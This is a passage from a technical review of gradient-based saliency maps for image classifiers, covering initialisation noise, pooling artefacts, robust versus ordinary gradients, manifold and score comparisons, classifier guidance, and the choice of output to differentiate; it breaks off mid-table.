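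Weight decay removes the leftover part, since no update from the data restores it. Starting with smaller weights also reduces it. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) tests both remedies on small nonlinear networks, using seven training points on a line in two dimensions and 25 on a plane in three dimensions. With a standard initialisation, a small step away from the line or plane was enough to change the predicted class. Smaller initial weights or regularisation made the decision boundary almost perpendicular to the line or plane, so these steps had much less effect.

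Real images usually vary at least a little in every direction. CIFAR-100 has 50,000 training images and only 3072 pixel values per image, so weighted sums of its images can probably produce any pattern. But training is slow in directions where the images vary little. For a linear model with a squared-error loss, the influence of the initial weight in a direction with variance v shrinks as exp(−vt), where t is the number of steps times the step size. At t = 100, almost none of it remains if v is 1, but 90% remains if v is 0.001. Neighbouring pixels in photographs usually have similar values, so fine pixel-to-pixel patterns have little variance and their initial weights fade most slowly.

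In a deep network with a fully connected first layer, training also changes each row of W₁ only by adding multiples of training inputs. Any part of the gradient map outside the span of those inputs therefore comes from the layer's initial weights, though the trained layers above can magnify it. A convolutional first layer operates on small patches instead of whole images, and these patches usually span all possible directions, so leftover initial weights can explain less of the gradient map there.

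The leftover part differs between classes because the initial weights do, so it changes the network's own posterior for inputs away from the data. A gradient map that shows this part correctly describes how the network would respond if the input moved away from the data, even though the part is unrelated to the data's class densities or true posterior.

### Networks that differ only by chance

Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, measured how much of a logit gradient depends on chance. They trained 30 networks of the same design on the same images, varying only the random initial weights and batches. For each test image, they computed the mean gradient over the networks and the standard deviation at each pixel. The signal-to-noise ratio is the length of the mean gradient divided by the length of the vector of standard deviations,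 where "signal" means whatever the networks have in common.

| Images | VGG19 | ResNet-18 | ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.436 | 0.555 | 0.435 |
| Imagenette (ten classes from ImageNet) | 0.585 | 0.589 | 0.444 |

The noise was larger than the signal in every case. At a ratio of 0.589, the signal makes up about a quarter of a gradient's squared length, and the average cosine similarity between two networks' gradients is roughly 0.26, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. The true ratios are probably slightly lower, since an average over 30 networks still contains some noise, and even pure noise would give a ratio of about 0.18. Yet the ResNet-18 networks trained on Imagenette were about equally accurate, with validation accuracies between 87.4% and 89.1%. In some of the paper's examples, which Woerl and colleagues chose for their variability, the maps of two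 networks highlighted almost entirely different parts of the image.

These networks were trained with Adam and a fast schedule, but the noise was also larger than the signal with plain stochastic gradient descent, where the signal-to-noise ratio was 0.79. In smaller networks trained on pictures of clothing, adding depth lowered the ratio and adding width raised it. Nonlinear layers lowered it sharply. A single linear layer was among the least noisy designs, as expected, because its training problem is convex and has no separate local minima.

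Leftover initial weights account for only part of the variation. Woerl and colleagues also trained ResNet-18 networks from the same initial weights, which raised the ratio from 0.694 to 0.830. Anything that survived from those weights would be identical in all of these networks and count as signal. The new ratio implies that about 70% or more of the noise variance remained, so most of the noise must come from the random batches, whose small effects can grow during nonlinear training.

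The result is evidence against the hypothesis that a logit gradient approximates the true class-conditional score. That score is the same for every network, so gradients that differ this much can't all be close to it. At a ratio of 0.589, the gradients' average squared distance from any fixed target is at least 2.9 times the squared length of the mean gradient. The same reasoning rules out a close match with the gradient of the true posterior. Each gradient could still describe its own network's posterior, because the networks may have learned posteriors that agree on most labels but differ in their slopes.

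Some of the variation may also lie in the mean logit. Woerl and colleagues measured the full logit gradient, and avoided the gradient of the probability because it vanishes when a network is very confident. The gradients of the centred logits don't vanish in this way, so repeating the measurement with them would show how much of the noise is in the posterior.

Averaging the maps of n independently trained networks improves the ratio by a factor of √n, so 30 networks raise it from 0.589 to 3.2. Woerl and colleagues also generated images by raising a class's logit in 20 networks at once. These images often looked cleaner and showed more complete class features than images from one network. The networks therefore share structure that comes from the data. Averaging keeps both the class densities and the differences between them, so we still don't know which of the two this structure reflects.

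An averaged map is exactly the gradient of the averaged logits, so it explains the ensemble rather than any single network. This suits Woerl and colleagues, who wanted to learn about the data, such as which features of a tissue sample predict the course of a disease. But someone who needs to know why one particular network made a decision can't discard that network's peculiarities as noise.

### Fine-grained noise from downsampling

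Averaging over networks of the same design can't remove the effects of that design. Image classifiers usually shrink their internal feature maps in several stages. *Saliency Strikes Back* (Muzellec, Fel and colleagues, 2024) found that these stages put fine-grained noise into the gradients. A common method is max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small block. A small change to any other value in the block doesn't affect the output, so a gradient of 1 arriving at a 2 × 2 block passes entirely to one position and leaves zeros at the other three. Average pooling would pass 0.25 to each. Repeated over many blocks, max-pooling gives the gradient a checkerboard-like pattern.

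Strided convolutions, which apply a filter only at every second position, for example, have a similar effect. In one dimension, a filter of width three that moves two positions at a time covers every other position twice and the rest once, so the gradient tends to alternate from one position to the next.

Muzellec and colleagues measured the share of high frequencies, meaning rapid changes from pixel to pixel, in the gradient at each layer of a ResNet-50. The share jumped at the max-pooling layers, and the trend was similar in an untrained network. Replacing max-pooling with average pooling reduced the share. Since this high-frequency texture appears without training, it can't be evidence that training has captured the distribution of images.

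When the image was altered slightly, a gradient without its high frequencies predicted the change in the network's output almost as accurately as the full gradient did, and much better than a shuffled or zero gradient. The fine texture is a real property of the derivative at one exact input, but it adds little to predictions of how the network responds to changes of the size tested.

### Images from weight gradients

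*Discriminative Score Function* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence that ordinary training leaves a trace of the data in a network. Its method generates images from networks that were not trained to generate anything: a ResNet classifier, the object detector DETR, and DINOv2, an image encoder trained without labels. The method does not retrain the network and needs no class label or separate image generator.

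It starts from random noise and changes the image step by step. At each step it makes two altered copies of the current image, for example by cropping it or changing its colours, and computes the network's internal features for both. The loss is one minus the cosine similarity of the two sets of features. The method then calculates g_l, the gradient of this loss with respect to the weights θ_l of each selected layer l, and changes the image to reduce

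Σ_l ‖ g_l/‖g_l‖₁ + θ_l/‖θ_l‖₁ ‖₁

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values. This quantity is smallest when g_l points in the opposite direction to the weights. A gradient-descent step on such an image would push the weights further in the direction they already have.

The reason for this choice is the same as for the linear classifier. Once training with weight decay converges, the weights are proportional to the sum of the negative loss gradients of the training images. An image whose gradient fits this sum should therefore resemble the training images. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that this relation is only approximate for real networks. They also replace the training loss with the similarity loss, on the grounds that both tend to fall during training.

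The classifier mostly produced single objects, while the detector produced scenes with several object-like regions, which is a plausible difference. When Lee and colleagues steered the classifier towards "analog clock", the clocks repeatedly showed 10:10, and plates appeared with wine glasses and other dishes. These details suggest that the network had retained regularities of its training photographs that are not needed to name the object.

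The generated images were also useful for quantisation, which reduces a network's numerical precision and requires sample images to set the range of its internal values. At 4-bit precision, DINOv2 features gave a nearest-neighbour accuracy of 58.9% when calibrated with 100 generated images and 58.0% with 100 real photographs. This shows that the generated images produce realistic activity inside the network, but not that they follow the distribution of real images. Some of their natural appearance may come from the choice of alterations and from an optional penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels. Running the method on an untrained network would help separate these influences.

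None of this shows that logit gradients contain the same information. The method differentiates a weight gradient with respect to the image, so it uses second derivatives that combine weights and pixels, while a gradient map uses only the first derivative of one output. The method also works for DINOv2, which has no class logits. If a classifier's features are taken from before the last layer, adding the same function of the input to every logit would change the gradient maps but not the generated images.

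Lee and colleagues generate images of a chosen class using classifier guidance, but replace the marginal score with their own update. The information about typical images therefore comes from that update, not from the classifier's output gradient. They call the update a score function but have not shown that it equals the marginal score. It is the gradient of a measure of how well an image fits the weights, and that measure need not match the log of the images' true density.

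## What the gradients of standard and robust classifiers line up with

Several experiments compare gradient maps with something outside the network, such as the pixels that a new network needs for the task, the directions in which realistic images vary, or the score estimated by a separate generative model. Most also compare ordinary networks with robust ones. The usual way to make a classifier robust is adversarial training, which at each step searches for the small change to an image that raises the loss most, within a fixed size limit, and trains the network on the changed image.

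### Retraining on masked images

People who read gradient maps usually assume that pixels with larger gradients matter more to the prediction. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli tested this assumption in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021) with a procedure called DiffROAR. For every training and test image, they computed the gradient of the predicted class's logit and ranked the pixels by the absolute value of the gradient. They then made two copies of the dataset, one with only the top k per cent of each image's pixels and the other with only the bottom k per cent, setting the rest to zero. They trained a new network of the same design on each copy. DiffROAR is the accuracy on the top copy minus the accuracy on the bottom copy. A random ranking scores zero on average, and a negative score means that the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful.

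The network is retrained because one that has never seen mostly blank images may fail on them regardless of what the blanks hide. Hooker and colleagues introduced this step in an earlier test, remove and retrain (ROAR), but did not compare the two ends of the ranking.

Ordinary networks scored poorly. A fully connected network trained on photos of house numbers had positive scores at every k below 100, but one trained on photos of clothing did no better than a random ranking. ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet had negative scores whenever less than about 40% of each image remained. Adversarially trained networks did much better, and larger budgets raised their scores further. On the house numbers, with 10% of each image kept, they beat the ordinary network by roughly 10 to 30 percentage points. With 20% kept, three other designs trained on CIFAR-10 scored about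 −5, 2 and 1 points after ordinary training and about 15 points after adversarial training.

In an additional check, Shah and colleagues repeated the test on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with the gradient of the loss, which a shift shared by all the logits cannot affect, and found the same pattern. The part of the logits that cross-entropy leaves free therefore cannot explain the ordinary networks' failure, and adversarial training must also have improved the gradients of the posterior itself. Because a robust network has a different posterior and, in these experiments, lower accuracy on unaltered images, its gradient map cannot be treated as a cleaner picture of what the ordinary network does.

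### Information that survives the mask

Cai, Ardoin and colleagues criticised retraining tests in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (2026), mainly because a retrained network can use information that the original network ignored. Suppose that a dog's muzzle and its ears each suffice to identify it, and that a network uses only the muzzle. A perfect map of that network would highlight the muzzle. But if someone masked the muzzle and trained a new network, the new network could learn to use the ears instead, and the map would look worthless. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their test also assumes that retrained networks learn the same features as the original.

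A more specific problem arises when the ranking takes account of sign, so that the mask removes the pixels that most favour the correct label. Suppose a dataset has 100 photographs of dogs and 100 of wolves, with pointed ears in 30 of the dog photographs and 90 of the wolf photographs. Pointed ears are evidence for "wolf" and against "dog", so the mask removes them from the wolves and leaves them on the dogs. Pointed ears then appear only in dog photographs, and the retrained network becomes accurate because the map was right about the ears. Cai and colleagues call this the Sign issue. DiffROAR's main results avoid it by ranking absolute values, but the shape of the mask may still reveal the label, because the map depends on the predicted class.

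Cai and colleagues repaired the test in two ways. They retrained only the last layer of the original network, which leaves less room to learn new features. They also compared images that kept the pixels with the highest attributions with images that removed the pixels with the largest absolute attributions. The table gives the area between the two curves of accuracy against the share of pixels removed, and higher is better. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image.

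| Network and images | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network, MNIST digits | 26.01 | 39.48 | 72.48 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | −1.44 | 5.24 | 20.03 |
| EfficientNet-B0, STL10 | −0.41 | 0.92 | 21.67 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 2.84 | 9.58 | 21.50 |
| Swin-T, ImageNet | −5.02 | 14.43 | 3.31 |

The plain gradient scores near or below zero on everything except the handwritten digits, so ordinary networks still do poorly on the repaired test. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the plain gradient, because its sign shows whether brightening a pixel would raise the output, not whether the pixel's presence supports the class. Cai and colleagues did not test adversarially trained networks, so the advantage that Shah and colleagues found for robust gradients still rests on the older test.

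All these tests set pixels to zero, which is a large change, while a gradient describes the network's response only to very small changes. A low score shows that the gradient is a poor guide to which pixels carry the information, even though backpropagation computes the response to small changes exactly.

### Digits that are not in the image

Nobody knows in advance which pixels of a photograph a network should use, so Shah and colleagues built BlockMNIST, a dataset in which the relevant pixels are known. Each image consists of two square blocks, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other, the null block, contains the same pattern of lines in every image and gives no information about the class. The digit is equally likely to be in the top or bottom block.

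Ordinary and robust networks both reached 99.99% accuracy on new images, and blanking the null block changed almost none of their predictions. The logit gradients of the robust networks highlighted only the digit, but those of the ordinary networks also highlighted the null block, with digit-like shapes where the null pattern was. When Shah and colleagues always placed the digit in the top block, the ordinary networks' gradients no longer highlighted the null block. They concluded that the gradient map of one image can contain features that matter only in other images, and called this feature leakage. Five other attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, showed the same leakage.

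Shah and colleagues then proved that leakage can occur in a simpler setting. In its smallest version, an input has ten numbers. One of the first five is 1 for the plus class or −1 for the minus class, and the other nine are zero. For a very wide network with one hidden layer, there is a maximum-margin classifier whose loss gradient is equally large at all of the first five positions, for every input. They found the same pattern in an ordinary trained network, while the gradient of an adversarially trained one highlighted only the position that held the 1 or −1.

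A simple example shows why adversarial training changes a classifier's gradients. A classifier that adds up the first five numbers gives the input (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) a total of 1. An adversary who may change each number by 0.35 can lower the total to 1 − 5 × 0.35 = −0.75 and flip the label. A network that treats values between −0.35 and 0.35 as zero resists the attack, because the altered first number is still 0.65 and the other four no longer count. Its gradient is zero at the positions that hold a 0, so its gradient map highlights only the 1.

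The equal weights correctly describe the network's own posterior, since adding 0.1 at any of the five positions would raise the probability it assigns to plus. They can't result from a shared shift, because this network has a single logit, which equals the log-odds. But they don't match the true posterior. If we add a little Gaussian noise to the data, so that both class densities exist everywhere, the gradient of the true log-odds at (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) gives each of the other four positions a quarter of the first position's weight. Some leakage is therefore correct, because the nearest minus examples have their −1 in one of those four positions, at a distance of 1.41, while the one with −1 in the first position is at a distance of 2. The class-conditional score at this input is almost exactly zero in all five positions, because the input sits at a peak of the plus density.

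In BlockMNIST itself, the images of the other class that are most similar to a given image should have the other digit in the same block. The null pattern is then equally probable under both classes, so the gradient of the true posterior should be close to zero in the null block. Leakage in the ordinary networks is thus an error relative to the data, although it accurately describes how those networks respond.

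Random initial weights do not seem to explain it. Shah and colleagues compared the gradients of ordinary networks before and after training on four image datasets. The values were uncorrelated, and those after training were at least ten times larger.

### Gradients along the image manifold

Realistic images occupy a tiny part of the space of all possible pixel values. Researchers often picture this part as a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than pixels. The tangent space at an image contains the directions in which the image can change slightly and stay on the surface, such as those that tilt a digit or thicken its strokes.

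Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues proposed in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (2023) that people find an attribution map meaningful to the extent that it lies in the tangent space of the image manifold. To test this on images with a known manifold, they trained an autoencoder on handwritten digits and used its decoder to generate a new dataset from ten variables. These images form a ten-dimensional manifold in a space of 1024 pixel values. They then projected each map onto the tangent space and divided the length of the projection by the length of the map. A random vector would score about √(10/1024), or 0.1.

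The logit gradients of an ordinary network scored 0.31 on average, compared with 0.68 for an adversarially trained network. About a tenth of the ordinary gradient's squared length lay in the tangent space, compared with just under half of the robust gradient's. Adversarial training also increased the share in the tangent space on CIFAR-10 and two sets of medical images, for which Bordt and colleagues had to estimate the manifold.

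A user study measured which maps people find natural, but not which maps describe the network best. Participants preferred the part of a map inside the tangent space to the part outside it in all 580 comparisons. But the tangent space consists of changes that the decoder can make to a digit, so projecting any vector onto it, even random noise, gives something that looks like strokes. Participants also judged that the gradient multiplied by the image highlighted the object better than the gradient alone, by 217 to 36, but the multiplied map contains a copy of the image.

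The manifold hypothesis is also compatible with logit gradients tracking either the class-conditional density or the class posterior. If the class-conditional scores lie in the tangent space, so does the gradient of the log posterior, because it is one of these scores minus a weighted average of all of them.

### Robustness away from the manifold

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, tried to explain why robust training moves gradients towards the manifold. They began with an equivalence. For a small noise vector u, the output changes by about ∇f·u. If the noise has variance σ² in every pixel value, the average squared change is σ²‖∇f‖². Noise that consists only of off-manifold directions gives σ²‖∇f_off‖², where ∇f_off is the part of the gradient outside the tangent space. Therefore, as the noise becomes very small,

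(average squared change from off-manifold noise) / (average squared change from all noise) = ‖∇f_off‖² / ‖∇f‖²

The left-hand side measures how sensitive the output is to unrealistic changes, and the right-hand side measures how much of the gradient lies off the manifold. If realistic inputs vary only in the first of two features and the gradient is (3, 1), both sides equal 1/10. A network whose output barely changes under unrealistic changes to the input must have a gradient along the manifold, and vice versa. The equality holds for any smooth function, including a logit, a probability or a density, so it is not evidence for either view.

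What needs explaining is why robust training should have this effect, since the penalties do not distinguish between directions. Srinivas and colleagues argue from the penalty on the squared gradient norm, which they split into two parts:

cross-entropy + λ‖∇f_on‖² + λ‖∇f_off‖²

A classifier can only classify the training images if its output changes along the manifold, so reducing the middle term eventually raises the cross-entropy. Reducing the last term does not raise the cross-entropy, because the training images do not vary in those directions. Training should therefore remove the off-manifold part first. They present this as a plausible argument, not a proof, and it does not carry over directly to adversarial training.

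Their experiments on CIFAR-10 fit the argument. They trained ResNet-18 networks with different amounts of three kinds of robust training: the gradient-norm penalty, training on noisy images, and adversarial training. They used an autoencoder to estimate a 128-dimensional tangent space at each image. With little or no robust training, the outputs were more sensitive to off-manifold noise than to on-manifold noise of the same size. As they strengthened the robust training, sensitivity to off-manifold noise fell steadily while sensitivity to on-manifold noise stayed about the same. Beyond a certain point, both sensitivities and accuracy fell.

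### The signal manifold

Bordt and colleagues compare gradients with the manifold of whole images. Srinivas and colleagues use a narrower one, the signal manifold. They divide each image into a signal and a distractor, the part that is statistically independent of the class. If dogs and cats appear equally often on lawns, the animal is the signal and the lawn is the distractor. They prove that the gradients of a Bayes-optimal classifier, one whose output is the true posterior, lie on the signal manifold.

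The proof uses the identity for the posterior gradient as a difference of scores. Call the distractor part of the class-conditional score d(x). If d(x) is the same for every class, the distractor part of the posterior gradient is

d(x) − Σ_j p(j | x) d(x) = 0

because the probabilities sum to one. The class-conditional score keeps d(x). An odd patch of lawn makes a photograph less typical of dog photographs, so the "dog" score points towards a more ordinary lawn, while the posterior gradient is zero there. This is the clearest difference between the two views in the whole of this literature, and it concerns pixels that anyone can point to.

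The theorem needs a stronger condition than the paper's definition provides. In the first pair of Gaussian classes, the second feature taken alone is independent of the class, so it is the distractor under the definition. But the log-posterior gradient at (2, 1) is (0.238, −0.238), which puts as much weight on the distractor as on the signal. The proof fails because it relies on d(x) being the same for every class. Here d(x) is −1 for the plus class and 1 for the minus class, because the two features share noise. The theorem holds if the distractor is also uninformative about the class once the signal is known. Photographs may not meet this condition, because the brightness of a lawn shows how strong the light was, which could help a network judge the true colour of the animal's coat.

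Srinivas and colleagues point out another restriction, which is that some datasets have no distractor. In ordinary MNIST the whole digit is signal, and in a dataset with many varied classes the background usually carries some information about the class. On such datasets, even a perfect classifier's gradient could highlight the entire image.

With this theorem, Srinivas moved away from the density hypothesis that he and Fleuret had proposed. According to the later paper, the critical factor is the distribution of the signal, not the data. An optimal classifier does not need to model the distractor, and good gradients leave it out, as the posterior view predicts.

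The move is only partial, because the signal also has a class-conditional density. In the second pair of Gaussian classes, both features differ between the classes, so both count as signal. At (2, 1), the class-conditional score is (−1, −2) and the log-posterior gradient is (0.238, −0.238). Both are gradients on the signal manifold, but their first components have opposite signs. A map that is blank on the background could still show either how typical the animal is of dogs or how it differs from cats.

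The theory and the measurements also concern different outputs. The paper defines a classifier's outputs as class probabilities, which stay the same when every logit shifts by the same amount. But Srinivas and colleagues compared scores with gradients of the logits, taken before the softmax. A network's probabilities could satisfy the theorem exactly even if its logit gradients contained a background.

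### Comparison with diffusion scores

Srinivas and Fleuret had been unable to compare logit gradients directly with the score of real images. By 2023, diffusion models offered good estimates of the score. Such a model contains a denoiser D(x, σ), which estimates the clean image behind a noisy input x with noise of standard deviation σ. The score of the noisy images is then

∇ log p(x, σ) = (D(x, σ) − x) / σ²

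Srinivas and colleagues compared this score with the gradients of networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet-64, which is ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels. They measured similarity with LPIPS, which compares the activations that two images produce in another trained network and agrees well with human judgements. On CIFAR-10 they trained each kind of network with ten random seeds.

The similarity between the gradients and the score rose with the strength of the robust training, peaked and then declined. From this and the noise measurements, they distinguished three regimes. Weakly robust networks are accurate but react strongly to off-manifold noise, and their gradients look like noise. Networks in the middle regime, called Bayes-aligned, are accurate and insensitive to off-manifold noise, and their gradients most resemble the score. Excessively robust networks react too little to realistic changes,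 so they become less accurate and their gradients resemble the score less.

This is the first quantitative comparison of robust gradients with an independent estimate of the score. For robust networks, the result is what one would expect under the density view. But the gradients of ordinary networks looked quite different from the score, which counts against that view.

But the comparison can't show that robust gradients follow the density rather than the posterior. Srinivas and colleagues wanted to compare robust gradients with the gradient of the true posterior but couldn't compute it, so they used the score of p(x | y) as a stand-in, on the grounds that both lie on the same data manifold. Two vectors in the same tangent space can still point in different directions. In the first Gaussian example, the class-conditional score and the posterior gradient are 45 degrees apart at (2, 1) and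 point in almost opposite directions at (5, 1).

LPIPS makes the comparison even more lenient, because it measures whether two images look alike, not whether they point in the same direction as vectors. If x is a clean photograph, D(x, σ) is probably a slightly smoothed version of it, so the score consists largely of edges and texture. Any gradient that traces the object's outlines might therefore look similar to the score. Comparing each gradient with a simple edge map of the photograph would have been a useful control.

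Srinivas and colleagues might have been able to estimate the posterior gradient they wanted but did not have, because they used both a class-conditional and an unconditional diffusion model of CIFAR-10 images. By Bayes' rule, the conditional model's score minus the unconditional model's score is the gradient of the log-posterior for noisy images. The difference would be small for images with an obvious label, and the errors of the two models might hide it.

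For ImageNet-64, Srinivas and colleagues compared the gradient of the predicted class's logit with the score for a given class. In their main CIFAR-10 comparison, they instead added up the gradients of all ten logits and compared the sum with the score of images of any class. This sum is ten times the gradient of the mean logit, so it is the one part of the logit gradients that does not depend on the posterior. The published pictures of it include networks with hardly any robust training.

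A resemblance between this sum and the marginal score is the kind of evidence needed to support the density view, but there are reasons for caution. Srinivas and colleagues did not report how long the summed gradient is compared with the gradient of a centred logit, so it could contribute very little to an ordinary map. The sum also differs from the marginal score of the implicit density model, which weights each logit gradient by the probability of its class. And adversarial training still uses cross-entropy, which under plain gradient descent can't change the sum of the class weights. The mean logit would then combine the hidden features using only the average of the random initial class weights. If the gradient of even this combination resembles the score, the likely reason is that all the hidden features of a robust network respond to realistic shapes. A supplementary test on CIFAR-10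 with the predicted class alone gave qualitatively the same results, which also suggests that the measure detects something common to many gradients of a robust network.

### Noise on an added letter

Adding a distractor to the images is a better way to distinguish between the two views. Srinivas and colleagues placed the letter "A" above or below each MNIST digit at random. The letter is a distractor because it is the same for every class. They added noise to either the digit or the letter and measured how much the network's output changed. The ordinary network's output changed less with noise on the letter than with noise on the digit, and this difference was much larger in the adversarially trained network.

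Measuring the logits in this experiment would distinguish the two views. Adding noise to the letter should sharply lower the log-density of every class, because the training images contain only clean letters, but it should hardly change the posterior. The logits should therefore change a lot in response to the noise only if they track the class-conditional density.

However, because the paper defines the outputs as probabilities, the published result is weaker evidence than the design could provide. If a network's logits were exactly the class log-densities, they would all fall by the same amount when the letter became noisy. Its probabilities would stay the same, so it would pass the test, as would a network whose outputs didn't depend on the letter. The result does show that the posteriors of robust networks depend on the signal, as the theorem implies.

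Shah and colleagues' BlockMNIST maps do use the logits, and the null block was blank for robust networks. But these maps come from clean images, in which the null pattern has exactly its usual form. If one smooths the data with a little noise, the pattern's density peaks at that form, so the class-conditional score is also zero on the null block. The decisive test would be to add noise to the null block and measure how the logits or their gradients change. This requires only a trained network and a few altered images.

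### Steering image generation

Classifier guidance is another external check. It steers a diffusion model with the gradient of a classifier's log-probability. Shifting all the logits by the same amount does not change that gradient, so guidance tests the posterior that the classifier has learned.

Vaeth, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers*, compared two classifiers trained to recognise female faces. They trained one on clean photographs and the other, which they call robust, on photographs with the kinds of noise the diffusion model removes. This differs from adversarial training, but it also teaches the network to handle unrealistic inputs. The first classifier could only guess before a quarter of the 400 noise steps had been applied, and its gradients changed abruptly between neighbouring steps. Without correction, guidance with these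 gradients pushed the images so far off course that it produced no usable samples, while guidance with the noise-trained classifier worked.

They then changed how they used the first classifier, without changing its weights. At each step, they used the diffusion model to estimate the clean image, applied the classifier to that estimate, and averaged the resulting gradients over many steps. With these corrections, guidance from the non-robust classifier produced better images of the target class than guidance from the noise-trained one, with a Fréchet inception distance of 13.9 from real images of that class. On a simpler dataset of sports balls, the same method raised the share of images that the guiding classifier classified as baseballs from 30% to 91%. That share may overstate the improvement, because the images were generated using the same classifier's gradients, but the distance from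 real baseball images also fell, from 155.2 to 18.5.

The gradient of an ordinary classifier therefore contains usable information about the class, mixed with components that make the gradient useless on unfamiliar inputs. The denoiser probably helps in two ways. It gives the classifier an input closer to the images it was trained on, and, by the chain rule, it multiplies the classifier's gradient by the denoiser's derivative, which is small in directions in which realistic images hardly vary. This multiplication removes much of the off-manifold part of the gradient, as robust training does, but without changing the classifier's posterior.

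## Choosing and reading a gradient explanation

Computing a gradient map requires choosing which network output to differentiate, and software often makes this choice without the user noticing. Wang and Wang pointed out in *Why Not Other Classes?* (2022) that classifiers written in PyTorch usually end at the logits, without a softmax layer. Popular tools such as Captum and TorchRay therefore often explain a logit, even with methods like Integrated Gradients that were proposed for probabilities. The table compares four outputs one could differentiate to explain the label "dog".

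| Output | Question its gradient answers | Does a shift shared by all logits change it? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One logit, f_dog | What raises the raw score for "dog"? | Yes | Can highlight pixels that affect no probability |
| Log-probability, log p_dog | What makes "dog" more probable, given all the other classes? | No | Shrinks towards zero as the network becomes confident |
| Difference between two logits, f_dog − f_wolf | What favours "dog" over "wolf"? | No | Ignores every other class |
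| Centred logit, f_dog − f̄ | What favours "dog" over the average class? | No | Gives remote classes the same weight as close competitors |

The earlier example, in which the single feature x has a mean of 0 for dogs, 1 for wolves and −10 for lorries, shows how much these answers can differ. Suppose the network's logits are the true log-densities.

| Output | Gradient at x = 0.5 | Gradient at x = −4.9 |
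|---|---|---|
| f_dog | −0.5 | 4.9 |
| log p_dog | −0.5 | 2.68 |
| f_dog − f_wolf | −1 | −1 |
| f_dog − f̄ | 3 | 3 |

Adding 7x to all three logits would change the first row to 6.5 and 11.9 and leave the other rows unchanged. At x = 0.5, where "wolf" is the only real competitor, the gradient of the centred logit has the wrong sign for showing what would make "dog" more probable. At x = −4.9, the gradient of the dog logit minus the wolf logit has the wrong sign instead. The posterior there is 0.73 for "dog", 0.27 for "lorry" and almost zero for "wolf". Lowering x still favours "dog" over "wolf", but it favours "lorry" much more, so "dog" becomes less probable.

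### Gradients that fade with confidence

With two classes, the gradient of the log-probability is a scaled copy of the log-odds gradient:

∇ log p = (1 − p) ∇ log( p / (1 − p) )

The log-probability gradient is 50% as long as the log-odds gradient when the posterior p is 0.5, 10% as long at p = 0.9 and 1% as long at p = 0.99. In the first Gaussian example, the log-odds gradient is (2, −2) everywhere, so the log-probability gradient is (0.02, −0.02) at an input with a posterior of 0.99.

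This matters little for a single map if the software rescales it to full brightness, but it distorts comparisons between images. If two images have equally long log-odds gradients, but the network gives one a probability of 0.5 and the other 0.99, the first counts 50 times as much as the second in an average over the dataset.

One can take out the same factor with any number of classes:

∇ log p_i = (1 − p_i) [ ∇f_i − Σ_{j≠i} α_j ∇f_j ], where α_j = p_j / (1 − p_i)

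The bracket is the gradient of the log-odds of class i against all other classes combined. It depends only on the posterior, does not shrink as confidence rises, and weights each competing class in proportion to its probability. For "dog" it is −1 at x = 0.5, which matches the comparison with "wolf". At x = −4.9 it is 9.87, close to the 10 that a comparison with "lorry" alone would give. Wang and Wang proposed this quantity as "weighted contrast" and showed that differentiating the softmax probability gives the same map up to overall scale.

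That shortcut can fail for very confident predictions. In 32-bit arithmetic, a probability rounds to exactly 1 once its log-odds exceed about 17. The usual backward pass then multiplies the winning logit's gradient by zero, but still subtracts a tiny multiple of each competing logit's gradient. After rescaling, the map shows only the competitors' logit gradients with their signs reversed, and a shift shared by all the logits changes it again. Computing the weights α_j directly, as a softmax over the competing logits, avoids this problem.

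Lerma and Lucas suggested the log-probability as a third option besides the logit and the probability. In their preliminary tests, it rarely gave noticeably different maps from the probability. Plain gradients must give the same map for both after rescaling, because the gradient of p is p times the gradient of log p, and rescaling removes the constant factor. Methods that add up gradients along a path of images can give different maps, because p changes along the path. Lerma and Lucas saw such a difference in one example with RSI Grad-CAM, which is a method of this type.

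They recommended logits for methods such as Grad-CAM, whose gradients may vanish, and probabilities for methods that add up gradients along a path. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) reports nearly the opposite for networks with a planted trigger, where researchers know which pixels should matter. Grad-CAM and its relatives tended to do better with probabilities and path methods with logits, while results for plain gradients fluctuated. The recommendation rested mainly on algebra, so the benchmark is the stronger evidence, at least for planted triggers. But a trigger that pushes one class far above all others is an easy case for a raw logit, and it does not test whether a map can separate two similar classes.

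### Explanations that name an alternative

*Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) distinguishes the question "Why P?" from "Why P, rather than Q?". Wang and Wang argue that people who ask for an explanation of a classification usually mean the second question, even if they name no alternative.

*Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018) illustrates the difference with a photograph of a zebra and an elephant. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a class's output back through the layers by fixed rules, produced the same map for both labels and highlighted both animals. A contrastive version highlighted only the zebra for the label "zebra". According to the paper, contrastive maps separate the classes but do not always make sense to a person.

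In Wang and Wang's example, a network misclassified a photograph of a black-footed albatross as a northern fulmar, with probabilities of 0.221 for the albatross and 0.731 for the fulmar. Blurring the pixels that Grad-CAM marked as evidence against "albatross" should have raised that label's probability, but it lowered it to 0.013. When they used the weighted contrast to choose the pixels, blurring raised the probability to 0.835.

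Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated the main experiments with their own code. They fine-tuned a VGG-16 network on photographs of 200 bird species and selected images where the second most probable species had a probability above 0.1. They then blurred everything except the regions that a map marked as positive or negative for a species. The table gives that species' share of the top two species' combined probability, averaged over the images.

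| Regions kept sharp | Original image | Chosen by Grad-CAM on the logit | Chosen by weighted contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
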